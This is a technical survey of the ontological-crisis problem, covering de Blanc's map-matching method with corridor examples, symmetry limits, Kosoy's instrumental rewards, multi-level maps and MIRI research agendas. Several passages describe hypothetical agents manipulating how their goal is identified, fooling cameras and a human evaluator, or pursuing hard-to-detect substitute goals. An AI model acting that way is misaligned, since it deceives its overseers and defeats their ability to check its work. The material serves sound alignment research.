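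Pärnpuu also includes changes of context. One of his examples is a machine that drives commuters to work to help the economy and then learns astronomy. A single journey contributes almost nothing on a cosmic scale, so the machine may neglect it. The terms in its goal all keep their referents, but the scale on which it measures success causes the problem.

### Does an agent with a fixed prior have a crisis?

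AIXI-atomic raises an objection to the idea of an ontological crisis. If designers use the same ontology to write an agent's utility function and its prior (the probabilities it starts with), the agent can never abandon that ontology. When it meets evidence that doesn't fit, it either becomes more and more confused or, if its hypotheses are varied enough, explains the evidence in the old terms. Its utility function applies in both cases without translation. The kind of crisis de Blanc describes requires an agent that explicitly replaces one ontology with another.

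AIXI-atomic does what the objection predicts. It explains quantum physics in terms of atoms, and it can always calculate the utility of any future it considers. It therefore satisfies the first of the four conditions for a solution, that the goal is defined, but fails the second, that the goal tracks the same external facts, because it has stopped counting the diamonds its designers had in mind. This failure is consistent with the objection, since a utility function can remain well defined without matching reality as its designers intended. In one respect AIXI-atomic is worse than de Blanc's agent, because it keeps planning, while de Blanc's agent has to stop, which gives its designers a chance to step in.

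The designers could be better off if the agent stays confused. Yudkowsky's agent has a limit on the length and running time of its hypotheses, and a hypothesis that includes the giant computer might exceed it. If the remaining hypotheses allow for random error, the agent could settle on an ordinary atomic universe and dismiss quantum effects as noise. It would then be bad at quantum physics, but its model would still represent the diamond on the bench as made of 6s, and it might keep making real diamonds.

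De Blanc also suggests giving the agent a fixed prior over many ontologies, so that it isn't confined to one. The programmers would write the utility function for one ontology and have a program translate it into all the others before they switch the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start. But the translations would have to be correct, and at least one of the ontologies would have to fit the real world.

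The objection is weaker against a more efficient representation. Even if the probabilities of possible worlds are fixed, a machine can store those worlds in different formats, and a counter written for one format can fail on another.

### What an observer would see

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, informally sorted ontological crises by their results in 2011, and Pärnpuu reproduces his typology. Armstrong sees no danger in an AI that can no longer make sense of the world, though he thinks this outcome is very unlikely. He rates the danger as low if the crisis scrambles the utility function so thoroughly that the AI can't influence its value, and very high if the AI still can.

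An AI that can't influence its utility is indifferent between all its actions. It might appear broken or repeat one movement forever, depending on how its program breaks ties. But exact indifference requires that no action changes the expected utility at all, so one unlikely hypothesis in which the old term still has a referent is enough to break the tie. AIXI-style agents give some probability to every hypothesis in their range that fits the evidence, so they are more likely to act on such a hypothesis than to remain indifferent.

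These bets would look bizarre. An observer might see the diamond maximizer ignore a mountain of usable carbon and send signals to nobody, or see a witch-hunting machine search empty cellars years after it had become almost certain that witches don't exist. The machine could still be dangerous, because energy, hardware and freedom from interference improve its chances in the remote world too, which gives it a reason to acquire them in this one. But people could at least tell that something was wrong.

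People would find it harder to notice a machine that pursues a substitute for its old goal. Suppose the diamond maximizer now stores large diamonds as single records but still models its chemistry experiments atom by atom. Its counter finds carbon atoms only in the experiments, so the machine makes specks of diamond in the laboratory rather than tonnes in a factory. Visitors would see real diamonds and might blame the low output on technical problems. Armstrong gives his highest danger rating to a related case, in which the new utility function resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to detect the change.

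## Translating the old goal into the new world-model

An agent whose ontology has changed needs a rule for applying its old goal to each state in its new model. De Blanc proposed one in 2011, in the paper that introduced the term "ontological crisis". For each new state, a program looks for the old state that behaves most like it and assigns the new state the same utility. The programmers have to understand only the first model, because the program matches the states itself.

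### A world-model as a set of tables

The method applies to *finite state models*, which have a fixed number of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the model enters a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The new state then determines the probability of each sensor reading.

The model consists of a transition matrix $T^x$ for each action *x* and an output matrix *A*. Every matrix has one column per state. A state's column in $T^x$ lists the probabilities of the states that could follow it after action *x*, and its column in *A* lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in that state.

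De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. The table below contains the matrix for stepping right, $T_0^R$, and the matrix for the sensors, $A_0$, with one column per cell:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
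|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T_0^R$: next state is cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $T_0^R$: next state is cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $T_0^R$: next state is cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $T_0^R$: next state is cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $A_0$: agent sees the left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A_0$: agent sees neither end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $A_0$: agent sees the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first column of $T_0^R$ means that a step right from cell 1 always leads to cell 2. The middle row of $A_0$ has a 1 for both cell 2 and cell 3, so these two cells look the same to the agent. The matrix for stepping left follows the same pattern in the other direction.

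### From new states back to old ones

The utility function *U* assigns a number to each state of the old ontology, $O_0$. The method needs a map $\phi$ from the new ontology, $O_1$, back to $O_0$, so that the agent can find a new state's old counterpart and read off its utility. The new utility function is $U \circ \phi$, which applies $\phi$ first, then *U*.

A new state may have no exact counterpart, so $\phi$ gives a probability for each old state instead of picking one. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that new state *j* corresponds to old state *i*, the utility of the new state is

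$$U'(j) = \sum_i U(i)\,\phi_{ij}$$

A new state that corresponds half to an old state worth 10 and half to one worth 4 is worth 7. Because a new state's utility is an average of old utilities, the agent can never rate it above the best old state or below the worst.

De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are *isomorphic*, meaning that one is the other with its states relabelled, the map should be that relabelling. An agent would have no reason to switch between two such models, but this requirement leads to a more useful one, that the map should nearly be a relabelling if the models are nearly isomorphic. This is more useful because two good models of the same reality should both resemble that reality, and therefore each other.

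### How the method scores a map

To measure how close a map comes to this ideal, de Blanc combines *bisimulation*, from computer science, with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, from information theory.

Bisimulation means that each model can simulate the other. Suppose you want to know what a step to the left does in the new model, but you can make predictions only with the old one. You translate the starting state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate that result back. Translating back requires a second map, from old states to new ones, which the paper calls $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse of $\phi$. The expression $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$, read from right to left, describes these three steps, and it should be close to $T_1^x$, the new model's own prediction. The same should hold when you use the new model to simulate the old one. The two models'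 predictions of what the sensors will show should also agree.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a forecast is from the truth. If a forecast gives an event a probability of *q* and the event happens, the surprise is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for a quarter. The divergence is the extra surprise, on average, from using forecast *Q* when the true probabilities are *P*:

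$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Someone who expects a fair coin to land heads 90 percent of the time has an average surprise of 1.74 bits per toss, against 1 bit for someone who knows the coin is fair, so the divergence is 0.74 bits. A perfect forecast has a divergence of zero. A forecast that rules out something that can happen has an infinite divergence. Swapping the forecast and the true odds changes the divergence, which is only 0.53 bits for someone who expects a fair coin when the true chance of heads is 90 percent.

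The method compares two matrices column by column and adds up the divergences, always treating the model's own matrix as the truth and the detour as the forecast. It then looks for the pair of maps that minimizes

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

The formula displayed in de Blanc's paper differs from this one in its two sensor terms, where it has $\phi^{-1} A_0 \phi$ and $\phi A_1 \phi^{-1}$. These products can't be calculated in the corridor example. There, $\phi^{-1}$ has four columns and $A_0$ has three rows, and those numbers must be equal for the matrices to be multiplied. The paper's prose gives the correct versions, $A_0\phi$ and $A_1\phi^{-1}$. Both models use the same sensor readings, so the readings need no translation.

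### From four cells to five

The agent in the corridor wants to stand at the right end, then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The new matrices have the same pattern as the old ones, with one more cell that looks like "neither end". Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that it might conceivably stop one step short instead, since the corridor is longer than it thought.

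He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, a procedure that starts from random numbers, makes small changes and keeps those that improve the score. The first table shows $\phi$ from the best of ten runs, and the second shows $\phi^{-1}$. Each column shows how one cell translates into the other corridor.

| $\phi$ | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
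| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| $\phi^{-1}$ | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New cell 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

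In $\phi$, each end of the new model corresponds to the same end of the old one, new cell 2 corresponds to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3. The new middle cell corresponds to old cells 2 and 3 with a probability of about one half each. Multiplying the old goal's utilities, (0, 0, 0, 1), by $\phi$ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent still wants to be only at the right end.

The sensors make this result easy to get. At the right end of the new corridor, the true reading is "right end" with certainty, and the translated forecast gives that reading a probability of $\phi_{45}$. The penalty is $\log_2(1/\phi_{45})$, which is zero only if the map sends the new right end to the old right end with certainty. But a designer could have defined the same goal as "see the right end", which would still apply in the new world-model without translation. The example therefore shows that the method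 works, but doesn't test it on goals that can't be defined by sensor readings, which are the ones that most need translation.

The simulation is less accurate away from the ends. For a step left from new cell 4, the detour goes to old cell 3, then old cell 2, and then to new cell 2 with a probability of 71.5 percent. It reaches the correct cell, new cell 3, with a probability of only 27.0 percent. Some error is unavoidable, because crossing five cells takes four steps and crossing four cells takes three.

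De Blanc also multiplies the two maps together to check whether translating a state into the other model and back recovers it. He finds both products close to the identity matrix, which would recover every state exactly. One of the products, $\phi\phi^{-1}$, contains an error.

The paper gives 0.137 for the entry in the first row and third column of $\phi\phi^{-1}$, but multiplying the first row of $\phi$ by the third column of $\phi^{-1}$ gives 0.001. The probabilities in that column should add up to 1, which they do with 0.001, but with 0.137 they add up to 1.136. The corrected product is even closer to the identity matrix than the printed one, and every old cell returns to itself with a probability of at least 85 percent. The other product, which starts and ends in the new corridor, is not very close to the identity matrix. The new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only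 27.6 percent, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result.

### Goals that the sensors can't pick out

A harder test is a goal about cell 3 of the old corridor, which looks the same to the agent as cell 2. The published map also gives a translation for this goal, and for one on which every step to the right is worth one more point:

| Goal in the four-cell corridor | Old utilities | New utilities |
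|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand in the third cell | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 |
| Be as far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 |

"The third cell" could mean the third from the left or the one next to the right end, which were the same cell in the old corridor but are different cells in the new one. The map gives full value to the cell next to the right end and about half to the middle cell. That compromise is sensible if the designers cared about position, but it may be wrong if they cared about a charging socket in the third cell, which neither model represents.

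The compromise also changes the agent's behavior by giving it a preference it didn't have before. The agent can't stand still except against an end wall, so in the old corridor it could be in cell 3 only on every other step, and it didn't matter whether it spent the other steps in cell 2 or cell 4. In the new corridor, it earns an average of about 0.75 per step by moving between cells 3 and 4, but only 0.5 by moving between cells 4 and 5.

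The third goal still ranks the cells in the same order, but the gaps between their values have changed. Each step to the right used to be worth one point, but the steps into and out of the new middle cell are worth about half a point each. In the old corridor, the agent was indifferent between cell 2 and an even chance of cell 1 or cell 3. Now it prefers cell 2, worth 1, to the same gamble, worth about 0.75.

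Repeated translation blurs a goal further. If the agent went back to a four-cell model through the same pair of maps, the goal of standing in cell 3 would become 0.856 for cell 3 and 0.134 for cell 2. The gap between them would fall from 1 to about 0.72, and to about 0.2 after five round trips. Real agents are unlikely to go back and forth like this, but one that learns continually may need many translations in a row. The goal of standing at the right end hardly changes, because the sensors fix it in place each time.

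### When two states look alike to the model

The method has a more basic limit, which a better search can't remove. Suppose that one can swap some states of the old model without changing any of its predictions. Let *P* be the matrix that performs the swap. Then, for every action *x*,

$$P\,T_0^x P^{-1} = T_0^x \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_0 P = A_0$$

Take the best pair of maps and build a second pair by replacing $\phi$ with $P\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ with $\phi^{-1}P^{-1}$. Each part of the score stays the same:

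1. When the old model simulates the new one, the detour becomes $\phi^{-1} P^{-1} T_0^x P \phi$. The swap doesn't affect $T_0^x$, so *P* and $P^{-1}$ cancel and leave $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$.
2. The forecast of the new sensor readings becomes $A_0 P \phi$, which equals $A_0 \phi$.
3. When the new model simulates the old one, the detour becomes $P \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1} P^{-1}$. This is the old detour with its rows and columns rearranged. The matrix on the other side of the comparison, $T_0^x$, looks the same after that rearrangement, so the method compares the same pairs of numbers in a different order and gets the same sum.
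4. The forecast of the old sensor readings becomes $A_1 \phi^{-1} P^{-1}$, which is again the earlier forecast with its columns rearranged, and the sum doesn't change.

The two pairs of maps therefore score equally well. But the first gives the new utility function $U\phi$ and the second gives $UP\phi$, and these can differ whenever *U* values the swapped states differently. The score doesn't depend on *U*, so we can't use it to tell which one is right.

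A small example shows how translation can reverse the goal. A sealed box contains either a diamond or a glass copy, and a button swaps them. The agent can press the button or wait, and its camera shows the same closed box whichever object is inside. Its model has two states, worth 1 for diamond and 0 for glass. Now the agent adopts a new model that is identical except for its labels. One perfect map matches diamond with diamond, and another matches diamond with glass. Both score zero, the best possible. The random starting point of the search determines which map the agent gets, and with the wrong one it works to keep glass in the box.

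De Blanc's own requirements produce this result, because they call for a relabelling that doesn't depend on the labels, and in this case two relabellings qualify. The corridor avoids the problem because its end cells look different. It would avoid the problem even without sensors, since enough steps to the right always lead to the right end.

Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 paper *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* suggests a reason to worry less about such cases. In one example, two hypotheses predict the same observations but reward different actions, so the agent could not find out by experiment which is correct. Kosoy compares this to a person caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster that has no effect on anything, rather than about people in Africa, whose well-being someone can measure.

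Kosoy, citing de Blanc, attaches rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state consists entirely of predictions about what the agent would observe under each possible course of action. Two states with the same predictions are the same state, so they can't have different values. A reward of this kind doesn't need translation because it already has a meaning in any ontology that predicts observations.

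The agent can still value things it doesn't see. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximizer with a shuttered box, where levers control machinery that bends scrap metal into paperclips. Opening the shutter shows the metal but also makes the machinery ruin it. The agent may open the shutter now and then to learn what the levers do, but must keep it closed most of the time to have any paperclips. One of the theorems guarantees that for every reward of this kind, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of how much reward the agent had when the experiment began, even if the experiment destroys what it measures.

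A drawback of this approach is that the designer has to express the goal in terms of possible experiments, and Kosoy leaves open how to convert a goal written in a single ontology into that form. Goals about what happens after the agent is destroyed are also awkward to express this way, since a bodyguard robot that stops a bullet with its own body makes no further observations.

An agent can't always recover a goal written in a crude early model by comparing that model with a later one. Suppose the old model has no scratch test and treats diamond and a softer stone as interchangeable. If the new model includes the test, it has a separate state for each stone, since only diamond scratches glass. But the old model didn't distinguish the stones, so the agent can't work out from the two models which new state its programmers meant by "diamond".

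### Size, sensors and search

De Blanc says that his method isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. The two corridor maps have 20 entries each. A model of a hundred on/off switches has $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$, so a map between two such models would have about $10^{60}$ entries. Richer world-models would need a method that matches objects and properties instead of whole states, and he lists finding one among the open problems.

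The search can also go wrong in small models. Hill-climbing stops when no small change improves the score, even though a very different map might score better. The corridor program found several of these local optima. A map from a poor local optimum still gives every new state a utility, so the agent would keep acting on a bad translation, and no obvious failure would alert anyone.

De Blanc's method requires the old and new models to have the same sensor readings and actions. He leaves open what to do when a machine gets new sensors or motors, and how to handle models that change continuously or divide time into steps of different lengths. The programmers still have to understand the first ontology, because they write its utility function by hand.

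### Replies and later work

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a discussion thread that opened on LessWrong in May 2011, one commenter thought that choosing and upgrading an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that searching for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". The symmetry argument supports part of this, since no amount of computation can supply a fact about the goal that the models leave out. But De Blanc wrote that he wanted to open the subject, not close it, and a definite algorithm makes it much easier to find where the approach fails.

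The other commenter liked the idea of matching models through bisimulation but asked why the paper used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. They also asked whether an AI that used it would change ontologies erratically. The asymmetry doesn't favour either model, because the total score includes each comparison in both directions and so stays the same when the old and new models are swapped, along with the two maps.

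The divergence also usefully forces the method to allow for uncertainty about where an old state belongs. A return map without fractions could reach only four of the five new cells, so it would rule out a cell that the agent can enter, and the penalty would be infinite. Even so, translating a goal in two stages may still give a different result from translating it in one.

Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, was more hopeful about a general method. He described a robot that collects spare change around the house until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function still needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input. Dai thought people face a similar problem with concepts such as pain and the self, and that one generic algorithm for moving between ontologies might solve many ethical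 problems. But he took seriously the possibility that no sufficiently principled translation exists.

A commenter on *Ontological Crisis in Humans* replied that the problem has too many solutions. Requiring the robot to keep collecting change in its original surroundings rules out some translations but leaves a great many others. This is a more general form of the symmetry problem, because behaviour in familiar situations doesn't determine what the goal means in unfamiliar ones.

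Another commenter suggested keeping the process that turns the world into the old model. The agent would apply that process to the world and then apply the old utility function to the result, which would give it values for the world itself. This has the same form as $U \circ \phi$, but it uses the agent's old way of perceiving things instead of a map that a program has to find. However, the agent also keeps its old mistakes. If its old process mistook glass for diamond, the agent will go on valuing glass after it has learned the difference.

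Five years after de Blanc's paper, Pärnpuu credited it with first defining the problem and found that the few later publications had discussed the problem only superficially. Some more recent work also maps between models, but for other purposes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), for instance, defines linear translations between models of what a human evaluator believes.

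*Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021) assumes that the agent already knows which old situations correspond to which new ones. It measures how badly the two models disagree by the smallest total change in probabilities that would make them consistent. Suppose an old weather model gives rain a probability of 30 percent, and a new one gives drizzle 25 percent and storms 15 percent. The new model gives rain 40 percent in total, so the old model has to move ten percentage points from "dry" to "rain". Both probabilities change by 0.1, so the measure is 0.2.

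Armstrong proposes using this number to indicate how severe an ontological crisis is in practice. It is low if the models make similar predictions, or if they differ only in situations that are unlikely to occur. He points out that it does not measure how different the new way of seeing the world is. If a diamond maximizer started to store a whole stone as one record and all its predictions stayed the same, the score would therefore be zero, even though its atom counter would fail.

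## Building a world-model in which goal terms can be found

De Blanc's method compares an agent's old model with its new one. A designer could instead write a program that searches the agent's current model for the object of the goal. If the agent starts to store a diamond as a single record instead of many atoms, the program runs again, finds the record and attaches the goal to it. But the designer can't write such a program without knowing what kind of structure it will search, so they also have to restrict the form of the agent's models in advance.

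The design of AIXI-atomic did this too crudely. It allowed only models in which the world is made of atoms, which settled what the world could consist of. Yudkowsky's other proposals restrict the language an agent uses to describe the world, and are meant to leave open what the world contains.

### Hypotheses that people can read

On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses an extreme example to show why AIXI would need some restriction. A program might predict AIXI's observations very well by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, and giving that civilization a reason to predict what AIXI's webcam will show. To count diamonds with this program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, work out how its members think and look for their concept of diamond, if they have one. It would then depend on them having already calculated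 how much diamond AIXI's own world contains.

He suggests giving the agent a *transparent prior*, which covers only hypotheses written in a language that people know how to read. The language should still be general enough to explain every computable sequence of observations, so that the agent can describe worlds its designers never imagined. The explanation that people would find natural also has to be the simplest one in the language. Generality alone doesn't ensure this. AIXI-atomic, for example, could explain quantum experiments, but only by means of its giant computer.

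One candidate is the *dynamic Bayesian network*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. The dynamic kind repeats the variables at every time step and lets arrows run from one step to the next. Yudkowsky believes these networks can represent any Turing machine with limited memory, though he had no proof to cite. Their advantage is that a program can follow the arrows back from the webcam's picture to the light that reached the lens, and then to the stone that reflected the light. An arbitrary Turing machine has no such arrows, so "the cause of the picture" doesn't refer to any particular part of it.

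Yudkowsky warns that a network's only natural way to represent the environment might be to simulate another program that represents it. For instance, a network has a fixed list of variables, but stones can break in two and new ones can appear. The simplest network that predicts the webcam picture might therefore simulate a computer running a program that tracks the stones. A search that followed the arrows back from the picture would then end in the simulated computer's memory.

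A richer language might avoid this. Yudkowsky imagines one that describes the world as a changing system of objects, with causal relations between them and a hierarchy of categories for similar objects. A category for diamonds could make a hypothesis shorter, because the fact that diamonds are hard would appear once instead of being repeated for every stone. The hope is that the best hypothesis would already contain such a category, perhaps as number 803,844 in a list that the designers know how to find.

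Yudkowsky doesn't describe a way for this proposal to fail, but he leaves two tasks open. Something has to pick the right category from the list, and a practical agent would also need procedures for estimating how much diamond each of its plans would produce. The list might also have no entry for diamond. An agent that spends its time drilling through rock, for example, might predict best with a single category for all very hard materials.

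### Picking diamond out of the model

The program could pick out diamond by its structure. In Yudkowsky's example, it searches for things W, each made of six smaller things X near six Y and six Z. Each W shares Xs with four other Ws in a tetrahedral arrangement. X, Y and Z are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the program doesn't need those names or advance knowledge of where the model stores carbon. When the model changes, the same program runs again, and the agent pursues whatever the program finds.

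This works only if the designers can guess how a future model will represent carbon, because a model that stores the whole stone as one record contains no Ws.

The description is also hard to get right. Yudkowsky mentions a shorter one, "things that are bound to four similar things", but it would also fit crystals of silicon and germanium, whose atoms have the same arrangement as diamond's. The longer description excludes those crystals but is too narrow. It requires carbon atoms to have six neutrons, while Yudkowsky's own definition of carbon allows any number, and about 1.1 percent of natural carbon atoms have seven. An atom inside a diamond counts only if it and its four neighbours all have six neutrons, which has a probability of $0.989^5$, or about 95 percent. The program would therefore miss about one atom in twenty, and an agent trying to raise the count would have a reason to separate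 out the heavier carbon atoms.

Another method is to define diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. The designers give the agent labelled pictures, and the program traces them back through the model to whatever produced them. The designers don't have to describe carbon, but every picture has many causes, including the stone, the lamp, the lens and the photographer. Yudkowsky expects both methods to produce ambiguous matches. He would rather have the agent ask its programmers than pursue a weighted mixture of all the candidates.

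He also notes a stranger difficulty, which he calls "Christiano's hack". Suppose an AI is advanced enough to reason about superintelligences in distant parts of the universe. If it predicted that one of them would run many simulated copies of it, each with the same sense data, it could not tell whether it was the original or a copy. With enough copies, it would conclude that its pictures of diamonds probably came from the simulator, and "the cause of the pictures" would be whatever the simulator had chosen. This matters only for an AI that takes such hypotheses seriously, whereas the ambiguity between the stone and the lamp arises with any camera.

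Running the search again after each change also gives the agent an incentive to manipulate the search. An agent that can influence how it stores its beliefs has a reason to choose a format in which the program finds more diamonds. If its goal depends on labelled pictures, it has a reason to photograph gravel and label the pictures "diamond". Yudkowsky therefore wants a proof that the agent has no motive to affect how the program identifies its goal. The agent would have to treat the boundaries of the category as a historical fact that its later actions cannot change.

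As a first experiment, he proposed an agent that learns a simple dynamic Bayesian network of an artificial world. Its goal would be about the cause of the cause of its sense data, and a program would have to find that variable in the network. Later versions would add information that changes the model, then worlds in which the model's structure is ambiguous. Hibbard's agent, whose goal was about the one variable it could not observe, resembles the simplest version.

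### Maps with several levels

The search for six Xs and six Ys assumes that the agent models diamonds in atomic detail. A realistic agent can do that only occasionally, so Yudkowsky expects it to have a *multi-level map*, a world-model that describes the same thing at several levels of detail and moves between them. In his example, an agent that wants to improve an aeroplane's lift thinks about the shape of the wings, but it thinks about atoms when it does chemistry and about nuclei when it does nuclear engineering. It knows in principle that wings are made of atoms, but it rarely models them that way.

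A goal for such an agent has to give consistent values at every level. A diamond maximizer might plan a factory in tonnes and a laboratory experiment in bonds. Its utility function has to give a tonne of diamond the same value as the roughly $5 \times 10^{28}$ carbon atoms that make it up, and it must not count a stone twice when the agent examines part of it more closely. Otherwise the agent's choices will depend on which level it happens to be using.

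Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had proposed a formal way to reason about probabilities with multi-level maps, even for an agent with infinite computing power. He regarded finding one as the first step towards a utility function that applies to such maps, and then towards one that rebinds itself when a map changes.

He thought even two levels would have been major progress, and he suggested the half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits, as a possible test case. At the upper level, 1 plus 1 gives 10, while at the lower level one logic gate produces the 1 and another produces the 0. The agent should be able to fill in only part of the lower level, such as a single gate that seems faulty. It should also handle uncertainty and learn the map from evidence instead of being given one built by hand.

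Multi-level maps may also help, because a discovery at one level often doesn't change the others. The discovery of quarks, for example, didn't change what engineers mean by a wing. Yudkowsky thinks the problem might be manageable if most routine updates leave certain levels unchanged, or come with a defined relation between the old model and the new one. He considers this most likely for an agent that doesn't improve itself and uses algorithms its designers know.

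### What MIRI's reports asked for

Soares and Fallenstein asked for multi-level models in their 2014 agenda, which also states the ontology identification problem in general terms. They were considering an agent that learns what to value from labelled examples. If the labels refer to parts of the agent's world-model, they may stop working when the model changes. If the labels refer to observations, the agent has to learn which objects they describe before it can learn which outcomes are good. They thought this probably required a better understanding of multi-level models. They left open how to build such models from sense data in a form that makes ontology identification possible.

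In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares uses diamond as an example. The programmers have an atomic model of physics, and they label each training example with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four others. To learn from the labels, the system has to find the atoms in each example, so the programmers inspect its first world-model and write a tool that finds them. When the system switches to a model of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool may find no carbon, leaving the system in the same position as AIXI-atomic.

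Soares suggests that the system could reinterpret its training data when its world-model changes. It might infer what the labels describe with the same method it already uses to infer a world-model from its sense data. Suppose the label "diamond" came with a video of a stone. Under the old model, the system would conclude that the label describes a lattice of carbon atoms. Under the new one, it would go back to the video and conclude that the label describes a lattice of nuclei with six protons. Because the video stays the same, it connects the two models without anyone having to compare them.

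The video doesn't determine which level of description the label applies to, so the label could refer to carbon, crystals or expensive objects. Soares wanted a method that finds the intended level even when the training examples don't correspond neatly to any level in the model. He called the approach promising but thought it needed new ideas before anyone could formalize it. The report appeared in 2015, and MIRI noted in May 2016 that a workshop on AI ethics had accepted a revised version.

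A commenter on Arbital doubted that the problem was this hard. The commenter argued that whatever process first taught a system what a "programmer" is can teach it again under new physics, or that the system's beliefs about the word will adjust along with its other beliefs. On this view, the problem comes from the diamond example, which is so simple that people are tempted to specify a model of the world by hand. The argument is convincing about beliefs, but the designers still have to connect the utility function to the place where the system stores its current belief about the word, and that place can change too.

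Soares found the same difficulty in systems that learn their goals from a model of their operator. The programmers would mark part of the world-model as "the operator" and write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from it. At first the system might model the operator as something that maximizes a simple reward function. Later it would model the same person as a changing part of the world made of cells, which are made of atoms, and so on. The mark and the rules would have to keep working as the model changed.

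*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses how to train a machine-learning system to pursue a goal in its environment, such as putting a sandwich in a room, instead of a goal about its sensors. The system might learn from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button whenever there is food. But those data fit the goal of fooling the camera, the scale and the person just as well as the goal of putting food in the room.

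They sketch a possible utility function. Suppose the system has learned a model with a set of possible states *S*. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designers note which state the system believes the world is in. They call this state *G*. A function $\phi$ summarizes each state as a short list of numbers, and

$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S) - \phi(G) \rVert$$

A state's utility is highest when its summary matches that of the sandwich state, and it falls as the distance between the two summaries grows.

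Whether this works depends on $\phi$. In state A, there is a real sandwich in the room. In state B, the system has put a printed photograph in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button. The sensor readings are the same in both states, but would differ if the system moved the camera. If $\phi$ is chosen to predict future observations, it should therefore give A and B different summaries. In state C, the system has connected its inputs to a virtual world that imitates A perfectly, whatever the system does. This is Ring and Orseau's delusion box. A and C lead to the same future observations, so $\phi$ may give them the same summary.

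Taylor and colleagues suggest looking at the moment just before C, when the system could still have backed out and seen that there was no sandwich. Suppose, for illustration, that the summary of that moment is 10 units from the summary of A. If the designers limit changes in the summary to 2 units per step, the summary of C must be at least 8 units from that of A, and the virtual sandwich gets a low score. But a real delivery also changes the summary from "no sandwich" to "sandwich", so the limit can't be too strict. A system might also get around the limit by entering the virtual world in many small steps.

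The sketch assumes that the system has already learned its set of states, and Taylor and colleagues don't discuss what happens when that set changes. One could perhaps play the recording of the sandwich to the new model, as Soares suggested for labels, to find a new *G* and a new $\phi$. Taylor and colleagues wrote that the approach still needed to be formalized and tested further. None of the three reports gives a way to build a multi-level model from sense data, or a program that reliably finds the object of a goal after the model has changed.

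### Causal abstraction

Causality researchers have worked out when a coarse model and a fine one agree, which is part of what a multi-level map needs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this theory to judge whether a simple explanation of a neural network is faithful to what happens inside it. The paper defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of the others. An intervention overrides some of these rules, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value.

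Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the fine model and $\mathcal{M}^*$ the coarse one. A function $\tau$ translates states of the fine model into states of the coarse model, and a function $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine one if, for every intervention *I* that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_I)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal{M}^*_{\omega(I)})$$

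"Solve" means finding the states that satisfy all the rules. On the left, we intervene in the fine model, solve it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first, then solve the coarse model. The two results must be equal. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a computer, which we can describe as hardware operating on bits of memory or, in less detail but still precisely, as assembly code.

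The same test applies to a diamond stored as one record. The two descriptions agree about cutting if halving the stone in the atomic model and then measuring it gives the same volume as halving the volume in the record. If they also agree about everything else the agent might do to the stone, a utility function *U* written for records can be applied to states of the atomic model as $U(\tau(\cdot))$.

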